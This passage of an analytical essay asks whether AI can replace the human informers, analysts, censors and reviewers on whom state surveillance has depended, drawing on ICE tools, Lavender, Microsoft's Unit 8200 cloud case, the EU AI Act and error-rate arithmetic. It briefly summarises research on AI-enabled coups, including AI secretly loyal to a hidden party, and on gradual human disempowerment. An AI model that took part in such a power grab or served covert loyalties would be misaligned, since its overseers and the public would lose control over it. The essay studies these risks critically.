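Premises 4 and 5 are about AI, so Stasi files can't settle them. The files can't show whether a language model, a program trained to read and write text, would pass over a joke about the president. Premise 6 needs both historical evidence and evidence about AI. David Robert Grimes's formula implies that a handful of insiders would probably keep a programme secret for a long time. But Liu Lipeng released thousands of forbidden posts on his own, so a few people may matter a great deal if they have the right job.

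Premise 3 is weak, but that is only partly reassuring, because people also owed much of their protection to a shortage of staff. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Mass Spying*, from December 2023, bases its argument on the shortage alone. It argues that phones and credit cards had already made it cheap to record where people went and whom they talked to, but someone still had to listen to a tapped call and make sense of it. An AI system can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. If Schneier is right, AI makes a surveillance state more dangerous even if its human watchers never spared anyone.

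### Tokson, Kulveit and Davidson

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, worries mainly about loyalty. He argues that a commander with automated police and surveillance has to win over far fewer people. In the extreme case, one person controlling the system could dominate an area without any human supporters. Machines would also carry out orders that a person might hesitate to follow. An autocrat's human employees can document and report abuses, which nobody could do if the whole process were automatic.

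His example of hesitation is from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. By Tokson's account, staff and members of parliament barricaded the doorways and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. A spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed one soldier's rifle. He pulled it free and pointed it at her, but backed down when she asked if he wasn't ashamed of himself.

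This example shows something a person might do and a machine would not, but it is weaker evidence about surveillance. The spokeswoman could shame the soldier because she was standing in front of him. Someone whose phone the state is tapping can't appeal to the listener, because she doesn't know he is there. Tokson also doesn't say whether anyone had ordered the soldiers to shoot. If nobody had, they used their discretion well but did not refuse an order. The Israeli second lieutenant whose refusal stopped a bombing in 2003 is a closer example, since he was a watcher.

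*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people tolerably well largely because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and this restrains it in two ways. It can't treat those people too badly, or harm too much of the population they come from, because they might overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. AI would weaken both restraints, even if nobody wanted to be a dictator.

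Kulveit and his co-authors expect ordinary incentives to bring this about. States compete with one another, and AI may be cheaper and faster than officials. It could also give rulers more control. They point out that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build up power of their own, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. The change might be popular at first, because people could enjoy less crime and less petty corruption. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to an oil state, which can listen less to its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

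This list of things a ruler would be glad to lose includes both corruption and principled objection. It isn't obvious that the public is worse off without the corruption, since it hampers a service whoever it is pursuing, though a particular dissident might well owe his freedom to a bribe. Losing the officials who object on principle is a different matter, and it is the part of the paper that bears on premise 3. The paper doesn't estimate how often such officials have made a difference.

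*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about small groups seizing power outright. Such groups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. The paper warns that AI could replace these people. The AI could be openly loyal to one leader, secretly loyal to somebody else, or so much more capable than other available AI that whoever controls it could overpower everyone else. The plotters could be heads of government or executives of an AI company.

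The three versions treat premise 5 differently. Tokson more or less assumes that machines obey. Kulveit and his co-authors make obedience a condition, and in their worst case the state serves no human, not even the ruler. For Davidson and his co-authors, obedience depends on how people build the systems, and they want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup. If developers can do that, whether premise 5 holds depends on what someone chooses to build, and a government that wants obedient watchers will presumably choose AI that obeys.

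### Which jobs has AI already taken over?

The best-documented recent examples of what the technology can do come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Many belong to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds, detains and deports immigrants. Tech Policy Press' *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology* counts 24 new AI applications at ICE alone, including tools to process tips and to review social media and the contents of phones.

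Members of the public can send ICE tips online, and staff used to read and sort every tip by hand. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the 2025 inventory, a large language model now summarizes each tip so that an analyst knows roughly what it is about before reading the details. The system also helps staff find urgent cases faster. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* adds that it can translate tips. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the technology, but FedScoop reports that it uses commercial models not trained on the agency's data. So a service that wants to sort denunciations apparently doesn't need to build anything special.

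In the Leipzig fitter's case, an analyst did this work, deciding whether a report meant anything. At ICE, a neighbour or colleague still has to send the tip, much as a workmate had to report the fitter, and an analyst still reviews it after the model has processed it. The analyst could still let the tip drop. But if the software has already marked it as urgent, that means disagreeing with a label that a supervisor may be able to see, which is harder to pass off as an oversight.

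Another ICE system, called ELITE, does clerical work. Criminal records and warrants often contain addresses that are hard to read or search. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* explains that officers used to spend a lot of time extracting these addresses, and that generative AI now extracts them and helps turn them into leads. Clerks in the Stasi's Department XII did similar work when they looked up names in the card index. Officers still decide what to do with a lead, and they still have to go to the address in person.

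That, at least, is the official description. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that the government classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS put 35 of its law-enforcement uses in this category, but not the tip system. It first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not. The department's position must therefore be that people, not the software, make the important decisions.

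The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) doubts this. In the inventory, DHS promises "human analysis and validation" of ELITE's results, but the ACLU replies that organisations selling AI often make such promises and that the oversight always seems to disappear. Based on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, it also thinks the inventory greatly understates what ELITE can do. If the ACLU is right, AI has taken over more of the chain than DHS admits, though the officer at the door is still a person.

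Moscow offers an example from a state that does pursue its critics. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries from the United States to China, including Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow Metro pay with their faces. Police have also used Sfera to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests, according to a summary of the paper in Tech Policy Press, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. A policeman at the barrier with a stack of photographs would have missed most of them, and if he recognised his cousin, he might have let him through. Sfera's software now does the recognising, though police still have to stop the passenger.

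A person can also stay in the chain without using much discretion. The Israeli army's Lavender system identifies suspected militants as possible targets, and Sania and colleagues find that its users could act on a recommendation without significant human review. An officer who merely approves a name on a list is in a weaker position than the lieutenant of 2003, even if he is just as conscientious, because the army doesn't need information from him.

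AI could probably take over some of the work of Chinese censors too. Weibo needed people like Liu Lipeng because a list of keywords could not show what an ambiguous post meant, and relying on their judgement gave them room to be lenient. In his 2023 essay, Schneier calls keyword censorship coarse and easy to get round. A language model that can summarise a conversation can also make a fair guess at whether a post is mocking the party.

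All these examples support premise 4 for reading, sorting, looking up and recognising. They give it much less support at the beginning and end of the chain, where someone hears a remark and someone acts on it. Both DHS entries describe saving staff time, not doing without staff. Some work that used to require human analysts is now automated, but *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier's website, probably goes too far in making that claim without qualification.

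How much of the fitter's case AI could handle depends mostly on where he complained. Software could transcribe and summarise a telephone call, leaving little for the listener in Department 26 to do. If he complained to a workmate over a beer, the Stasi needed the workmate, the case officer he reported to, and the owner of the flat where they met. A microphone in the pub that fed its recordings to a language model would make all three unnecessary, because no informant would have to meet a case officer. Schneier noted in 2023 that voice assistants such as Siri were already listening all the time, although nobody was yet saving the conversations. If the two men sat somewhere without a microphone, the state would still need one of them to report the conversation.

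Some political scientists think that people overestimate AI's usefulness for repression. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can help rulers identify opponents and extend coercion to more people, at least in the short run. They doubt the boldest claim, that a regime could use it to predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. Premise 4 does not depend on that claim, though. The Stasi's analysts could not predict the future either, as the autumn of 1989 showed. To replace them, software only has to work out what people have already said about as well as they did.

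### Is a machine reader less intrusive?

Some people would be glad to have software do the reading. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote the best-known defence of this view in a *Washington Post* article in December 2005, the month Americans learned of the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. The law professor Daniel Solove quotes the article at length on his blog, TeachPrivacy, to disagree with it.

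Posner notes that there is far too much data for people to read, so computers sift it first, searching for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. He argues that this sifting can't invade anyone's privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it protects privacy because most of the data never reaches an intelligence officer. The Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* concludes that scanning is therefore not a "search" under the American constitution, and that the government should need good grounds for suspicion only when it orders a closer look at what the scan has picked out.

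This view has considerable merit. Software would not have played intercepted sex chats to a roomful of soldiers, listened in on a lover, or used a report to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. People can reasonably prefer to have a machine go through their messages rather than a bored twenty-year-old.

People make a similar case for cameras that read car number plates, saying they treat drivers more fairly because they remove human discretion. The Cato Institute (2026) answers that the cameras only replace human subjectivity with software errors, such as confusing a zero with the letter O. Better cameras might fix those errors, but some objections to Posner would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

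One problem is that his view sets almost no limit on what a government may gather. As Solove points out, it would let the state put a camera in every home, as long as only computers watched the pictures. American officials have defined collection in a similar way. Schneier's *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014) quotes a 1982 Defense Department manual that counts information as "collected" only once an employee has received it for use in his work. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. He later justified this answer by comparing the agency's stored data to a library in which hardly anyone reads the books.

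Schneier's main objection is to what a computer can do after it reads something. A Google executive had defended scanning emails for advertising by comparing worries about it to worrying about your dog seeing you naked. Schneier replies that a dog can't remember the details or tell anyone, whereas a computer can store what it receives and alert a person, and you can't check whether it has. The same year, newspapers revealed that the British agency GCHQ had collected webcam pictures from millions of Yahoo users, and that a surprising number were sexually explicit. The agency had tried to limit how many of its staff could see them, but this did little to reassure the people in the pictures.

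The ACLU reaches a similar conclusion in a post about the NSA. It argues that whether surveillance invades our privacy should depend on how far it has consequences for us in the real world, not on whether the eavesdropper is a person or how clever it is. The post quotes Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, who defended a plan to profile airline passengers on the grounds that "the computer has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". But she assumed that no passenger would be flagged for a closer look, and the purpose of such a system is to flag some of them.

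Her point about understanding is also less convincing now than it was for software that looked for matching names. Whether or not a language model understands a tip, it can write the summary and suggest the category, and the result affects the person named in the tip. Tech Policy Press recounts a case, found by 404 Media, in which ICE's face-matching app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. ICE claims that the app gives a "definitive" answer about someone's immigration status, and an officer who believes that will act on a match, however little the app understands.

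Posner's defenders could accept all this and still say that it is better to have fewer people watching. They are probably right about abuse by individual watchers. But the six premises are about abuse that the state orders, and removing private motives does much less to prevent that. A soldier in Unit 8200 who was disgusted at having to record Palestinians' illnesses and debts could leave something out. A program with the same instructions would have recorded everything if it worked as intended, even though it had no grudge against any of these people.

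## The people an automated system still needs

A program that records every illness and debt still needs people. Even if a microphone in the Leipzig pub replaces the informer, people have to train the language model behind it and label the examples it learns from. Technicians, often working for a company with a state contract, keep the servers running. An official has to decide that complaints about the economy count as a threat. If the state wants to punish the fitter, a policeman or a factory manager has to do it.

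The last of the six premises is that the people still needed will be too few to matter. Whether this is true depends on what they can see and stop, and on how quickly the state can replace them. The table gives rough judgements, which will vary by country.

| Person | What they can see | What they can stop | How easily the state can replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the system works, but often not whom the police use it on | A feature they refuse to build | With difficulty if the system is specialised, easily if a commercial model will do |
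| Data labeller | Samples, with little idea of their purpose | Almost nothing | Within days |
| Cloud or maintenance worker | How much data there is, where it sits and sometimes what kind it is | The service, for a few hours | Fairly easily at a large company |
| Vendor | Contracts, bills and the customer's requests | The whole service | Within months if a rival wants the business |
| Official who sets targets | The purpose of the programme and its results | The programme, or part of it | At once, if the ruler has someone else he trusts |
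| Officer at the door | One person and one address | One arrest | Easily, unless many refuse together |

Labellers can leak what they see, but this may not help the people in the data. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that gig workers in Venezuela had posted pictures they were labelling to train a robot vacuum cleaner's software. The pictures came from test versions of the machine. The leak embarrassed the manufacturer, but it also exposed a woman who had been photographed on a toilet.

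Automation may also replace the officers who make arrests, though for now a person still has to take the suspect away. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that recognise a wanted person and follow him until officers arrive, and others that can knock a suspect over or fire a net at him.

### Leaks from two contractors

States buy much of their surveillance technology from private companies, and they can't easily vet every employee of a supplier the way the Stasi vetted its kitchen staff.

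NTC Vulkan, a Moscow company, built software for Russian intelligence agencies. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an anonymous source approached the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, about the company's work. *‘Vulkan files’ leak reveals Putin’s global and domestic cyberwarfare tactics* (Dissent, 2023), quoting a *Guardian* article, reports that the source was angry about the war and that such leaks from Moscow are extremely rare. The source wanted to show "what is happening behind closed doors", according to Paper trail media's *Vulkan Files*, a page by some of the journalists who investigated the documents.

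The journalists published their findings in March 2023. Silicon UK's *Leaked Vulkan Files Reveal Kremlin's Cyberwarfare Tactics* reports that the leaked files, more than 5,000 pages in all, showed Vulkan helping the agencies prepare cyberattacks, spread disinformation and watch parts of the internet. Five Western intelligence agencies confirmed that the files were authentic, according to Thubron's *Leaked 'Vulkan Files' reveal Russia's cyberwarfare operations*. But the files contained no verified list of targets and nothing linking the projects to known attacks, according to a *Washington Post* passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Russian Cyberwarfare Documents Leaked* (2023).

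The source had documents and found a publisher, but nobody outside Russia had power over its intelligence agencies. None of these accounts mentions a project that Russia gave up. The source leaked the files because of a war. The files run from 2016 to 2021, so if the source worked at Vulkan in those years, helping with surveillance had apparently not been enough to prompt a leak.

The second leak came from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked and spied for several government agencies. In mid-February 2024 somebody posted 190 megabytes of its documents and staff chats on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tsui (2024) reports that i-Soon's work for the state included targeting dissidents. Chinese police can order domestic platforms, but not Facebook or X, to hand over a critic's details. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes Mareike Ohlberg of the German Marshall Fund, who reviewed some of the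 documents, on the authorities' "big interest in tracking down users who are based in China".

The documents are almost certainly real. Two i-Soon employees confirmed them to the Associated Press, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also concluded with high confidence that they were real. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the security firm Mandiant, told Michigan Public (2024) that the leak was "narrow" but "deep".

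Nobody has established who was responsible. Hultquist suggested a rival intelligence service, an unhappy insider or a competing contractor. Two analysts quoted by Krebs on Security (2024) think it was an insider. The chats show that morale was low, and the upload came on the first working day after the Chinese New Year, from an account linked to an email address registered a month earlier. The timing shows that someone planned the upload, but that could have been a competitor as well as an insider.

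CPO Magazine reports that the i-Soon leaker claimed to be acting in the government's interest, because the company was "duping" it into buying poor services. If that was sincere, the leaker wanted the state to get better spying for its money. The leak would still be a disclosure by an insider, and it still gave dissidents useful information, but it is hard to count as an act of conscience.

Chinese police opened an investigation. An i-Soon employee told the Associated Press that the company had told staff to "continue working as normal", according to TechRadar's *Massive leak reveals extent of China’s foreign hacking activities*. GitHub took the files down for breaking its terms of service, but researchers already had copies. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers with hacking. As long as the defendants stay in China, the charges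 mostly restrict where they can travel.

### Microsoft and the million calls an hour

The 2025 reporting on Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls is a better test, because Microsoft could act on it. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit was already using software to rate the danger of each text message. It wanted Microsoft's help because its own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, let it keep the calls of millions of people, and the project's internal goal was "a million calls an hour".

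An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Other sources said that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Both accounts may be true. In the officer's example, a person had chosen whom to arrest before the army searched the archive.

An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what Unit 8200 was storing. But they knew that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space, and the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Some of the engineers on the project were veterans of the unit. Microsoft said it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians.

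Microsoft's first review found no evidence that the Israeli army had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that the review failed partly because "those who knew most told the least". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the *Guardian* reported that a later inquiry looked into whether Israeli staff had felt divided loyalties.

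Many of the employees who objected most loudly worked far from the project. Protesters interrupted the chief executive's speech at a conference in May 2025, and Microsoft fired five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. IHRB thinks outside journalism, rather than staff criticism or whistleblowing, made the company act. That distinction seems too sharp, since the journalists relied on people inside Microsoft and the intelligence services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, company president Smith (2025) acknowledges that some of these sources had information Microsoft "could not access" because of its promises to customers.

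Critics told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the storage and AI services Microsoft then withdrew were a small part of its business with the Israeli military, and that the withdrawal affected only one unit. Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that military officials told Israeli journalists the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, so the army's operations had not suffered. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but the unit did move its data within days.

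Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the *Guardian*'s questions about this, according to CBS News, and Amazon did not acknowledge a letter from EFF about its work for Israel. Amazon and Google won a large Israeli government cloud contract called Nimbus in 2021. The Wire reports that, according to leaked documents, the contract forbids them to cut Israel off as Microsoft did, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and sets heavy penalties for doing so. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* reports that Microsoft bid for the same contract and lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms.

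In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry also warned that European courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services if the data contributed to human-rights violations. The state responded to Microsoft's ability to refuse service by turning to Amazon and Google, which had signed away that right. By May 2026 defence units were estimated to have moved a significant part of their cloud systems to the two companies, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft kept mainly simple applications such as desktop software.

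Microsoft changed more than the state did. The head of its Israeli subsidiary and several other managers left. In its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to review how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States. Such a clearance can require an employee to keep secrets from his own employer. The company has also opened an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. But its investigators did not look at what the unit had stored, citing customer privacy, so Microsoft could not say exactly what was on its own servers.

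Berger welcomes technology companies as a check on surveillance because courts often defer to governments on security. However, Microsoft's executives, like individual leakers, are unelected. Berger asks how far the check should go, and whether Microsoft should stop selling Word and Excel to the unit if it objects to the surveillance itself. He also warns that if companies often withdraw their services, security agencies may stop relying on them.

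### A rule that two people must agree

A law can require people to check an automated system's results. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does this for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

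The Act's introductory text makes the requirement fairly light. One of the two people can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

The main exception lets EU or national lawmakers who consider the two-person requirement disproportionate waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. These are the authorities most likely to arrest or deport somebody after a match. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so Article 14 would not require a European counterpart of Unit 8200 to have even one reviewer.

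The rule does not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it from August 2026, but in July postponed the duties for this kind of system to 2 December 2027.

### What a reviewer can stop

Even a reviewer with legal authority may agree with the machine by default. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a person in front of a military AI system creates "a false sense of security". The problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, sometimes when other evidence contradicts it.

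She doesn't always recommend more human control. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer does it better and a pilot's correction could cause a crash. She thinks armed forces can reduce automation bias through testing and training. In an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024, she and Michael Horowitz found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make a reviewer rely on AI too much.

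Reviewers also need time. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had used the Lavender targeting system. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added little more than a stamp of approval. At that rate, one person could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. The army replied that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

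Liu Lipeng had far less time for each Weibo post and was still lenient, because letting everything through takes no thought. A reviewer of face matches could likewise reject all of them. But the reviewer's superiors would soon notice if the software recorded his decisions and his colleagues were approving nearly everything.

If each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of blocking a match out of sympathy, requiring two reviewers raises the chance that at least one blocks it to almost 2 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewers may not decide independently and a supervisor may be able to pass the match to another pair.

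The more serious limitation is that Article 14 requires reviewers to check whether the person in the picture is the person in the database, but not whether the police should be looking for him. Suppose police want to identify 10,000 people at a peaceful protest, and 50 reviewers share the work. With two checks per match, each reviewer compares 400 pairs of photographs. If the reviewers correct every mistake, the police will have an accurate list of protesters.

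Some reviewers might work out what the list was for, especially if they talked to one another. But the person who ordered the search already knows, and the engineer who set up the database may too. Either of them could expose the whole programme with one document. A reviewer who leaked his 400 matches could prove that the police were identifying people, but perhaps not who had ordered it or why. One engineer with a conscience and access to the project's plans could do more to stop abuse than all 50 reviewers.

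The Microsoft case suggests why a state might not worry much about this engineer. Unit 8200 worked partly with its own veterans, who understood the project and apparently said little about it. Yet people in Israeli intelligence talked to the reporters, so selecting insiders for loyalty did not keep the programme secret.

### Legal protection for AI staff

Since August 2026, a 2019 EU directive on whistleblowers has protected engineers who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors and former workers, and forbids employers to punish them for reporting. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The directive protects them for going to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

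This would probably not help an engineer working on an intelligence service's archive. The directive does not override national rules on classified information. The AI Act excludes national-security systems, so the archive might not breach the Act.

In the United States, an employee's protection depends on the state and on what the employee reports. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of companies that build the most powerful models, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. They can report breaches of the law and catastrophic dangers, which the law defines in terms of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

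An employee who found that a government customer was using a model to sort dissidents' emails would usually fall outside SB 53, since reading emails does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, but the government might have made the surveillance legal. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill with wider protection for AI staff, which would cover reports of violations of federal law and of substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would still have to fit a complaint about political surveillance into one of those categories.

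None of these laws would reach the Vulkan source in Moscow or an i-Soon employee in China.

### Courts and civilian boards

Tokson would rather restrict the programme than rely on somebody to expose it. He wants American courts to assume, when judging AI surveillance, that police will use it everywhere and aggressively. Courts could let police search stored camera footage after someone had reported a crime, but only for places or people clearly connected with that crime. Courts or legislatures could also limit such searches to serious crimes and ban crime reports generated by the software.

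Under these limits, the police could not identify 10,000 peaceful protesters, however accurate the matches were. Tokson does not require an individual warrant based on probable cause in every case, so his standard is looser than the one American courts often apply to protect privacy. He accepts this because he mainly wants to stop a police force from gaining unchecked power.

He also proposes local civilian boards that could decide which crimes AI may police, hear complaints, and approve or reject whole uses of a system. Such a board would consider whether a system should be used for a given purpose at all, a question Article 14 leaves out. Because it would see complaints from many people, it might also notice patterns that no single reviewer could.

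A board, however, can only judge what the police show it. The US Army hid files from Senator Ervin, who had far more power than a town's volunteers, and he learned about them because former agents talked. If software replaces most of those agents, a board would need the right to inspect the system's logs and instructions, and someone on its staff who could understand them. An elected city council might agree to that, but a ruler who had bought the system to watch his opponents would have no reason to.

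## Errors of machine watchers compared with errors of informers

Software that replaces a state's informers will also make mistakes. Some East Germans probably stayed out of the Stasi's files because an informer's report was wrong or missing, and a program that misreads a message might spare its author in the same way. If so, people would keep some of the protection that informers' errors gave them. How much they keep would depend on what kind of mistakes the software makes and how easily the state can correct them.

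### Why the mistakes differ

An informer who files a false report usually has a reason, such as pleasing his case officer or sparing a friend. Software has no such motives, and goes wrong when a harmless person resembles the people it is meant to find. According to Sania and colleagues, the Israeli army's Lavender system was more likely to pick someone as a target if, among other signs, they changed phones and addresses every few months, which is common in a war.

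Informers also make mistakes about different people. The workmate who protects the Leipzig fitter may denounce somebody else, and an informer in the next factory has other friends and enemies. But a program used across a whole country makes the same mistake about everyone who fits the pattern. When developers in Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, they found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. Many informers can make the same mistake too, for instance if every case officer in a district rewards informers for reporting plots in the churches.

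To check the workmate's story, the Stasi needed a second informer who had been at the table, or someone who could get the fitter to repeat himself. Police with a recording can run it through a second program in seconds.

A dishonest informer can use the service's trust in him to ruin a rival. Anyone who knows what monitoring software looks for can exploit it, as Liu Lipeng did when he mocked the Communist Party on Weibo. Such a trick works for everyone who learns it until the company changes the program, whereas a kind informer protects only the people he knows.

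Officials who control a system's records can do more harm. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, during a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from traveling to a protest by turning their covid health codes red. The red codes were fabricated, like a dishonest informer's report, but they affected a whole group of people at once.

### An invented example

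As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 10 million organise protests, and that a program scanning messages catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The program would flag 900 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Most of its flags would be wrong, even though it would judge about 99.9 per cent of the population correctly.

Let b be the share of organisers in the population, s the chance that the program catches an organiser, and f the chance that it flags somebody else. The share of flagged people who really are organisers is

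sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here b is 0.0001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.001, so the answer is about 8 per cent. The program flags 900 organisers and 9,999 other people. If an officer needs a working day to look into each name, 50 officers will need most of a year to get through the list.

The police could instead run a second program, with the same error rates, on the people the first one flagged. The table shows what happens if the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, if 1,000 of the false alarms have a cause that misleads both programs, and if the programs make exactly the same mistakes.

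| Check | Organisers on the list | Other people on the list | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program alone | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Second program, unrelated mistakes | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| Second program, 1,000 false alarms shared | 810 | 1,009 | 45% |
| Second program, all mistakes shared | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

A second check whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's removes almost every false alarm, but it also misses 90 more organisers. To get the same result, the Stasi would have had to place a second informer near each suspect. But if even a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, such as a slang phrase that both programs misclassify, more than half of the names that both programs flag are false alarms.

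AI makes it easy to correct unrelated mistakes by repeating a check, but repetition can miss mistakes that the checks share. Running the same software again may achieve nothing, as when ICE's face-matching app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. Buying the second program from another company might not help much either if both companies trained their programs on the same examples.

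A human reviewer can catch a mistake the programs share if he checks evidence they did not use. Lavender's reviewers spent their 20 seconds checking that the target was male, according to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite. Even a reviewer with no automation bias could not learn from that check whether the man was a militant.

It is hard to say how close real systems come to these invented rates. Sania and colleagues found little information about how anyone had tested four of the six systems they compared. Outside evaluators had helped to assess the other two, SlimmeCheck and the facial-recognition vans used by British police. Sania and colleagues give an error margin of 10 per cent for Lavender. If that means that one in ten of the people it named was not a militant, its list was far more accurate than the first list in the example, but a list of 10,000 names would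 still have marked 1,000 people for possible attack by mistake.

### Backlash or blind spots

Anastasopoulos and Lian think errors create a dilemma for an autocrat. Any program that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which it flags someone. If the ruler lowers the threshold, he catches more opponents but also more harmless people, who come to resent him and whose cases overload the police. If he raises it, he misses real opponents. He can have people check every alert, but then the alerts pile up and he loses the speed he bought the software for.

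They argue that better AI will not free him from this choice. Opponents are rare, so false alarms will outnumber them. Citizens change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. Local officials falsify the figures, hiding unrest when Beijing wants calm and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance.

The argument from rarity is weaker than they suggest, because more processing power can reduce false alarms. In their example, a program that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and wrongly flags about 10,000. They write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but more power makes it possible to run a second program with unrelated mistakes, which would cut the 10,000 to about 100, and a third, which would leave one. Their argument about people who adapt is stronger, because every program that relies on a telltale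 phrase will miss organisers who stop using it.

False alarms must also hurt the ruler, or he has no reason to avoid them. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's zero-covid policy. Health codes sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal, and anger grew until protests broke out in many cities in November 2022. On 7 December the government dropped most restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this sudden swing from strict to loose "threshold whiplash". However, the protesters were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been hard to bear even if every health code had been correct. And while the government loosened the covid rules, it detained or pressured some protesters.

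Xinjiang is a harder case for their argument. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines biometric, medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs. Sania and colleagues found that it treated people's emotions, among other things, as signs of criminality, and that simple rules determined who was detained. The system must have flagged many harmless people. A government that wants to control a whole minority has little reason to spare them by raising the threshold for flagging.

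### What people no longer say

A second argument, made by the political scientist Eddie Yang in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, is that repression makes a state's software less accurate. People who fear punishment censor themselves, which leaves fewer examples of dissent to train the software on. In Yang's experiment with Chinese censorship data, accuracy fell as repression rose, especially during political crises.

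Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes the experiment, in which Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Training on more posts of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where they could speak freely, improved it significantly. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, likewise warn that data from democracies are valuable to governments that use AI for repression.

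Imported data are of limited use, because people in China use puns and code words that rarely appear abroad. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that they do not give censors examples of coded speech.

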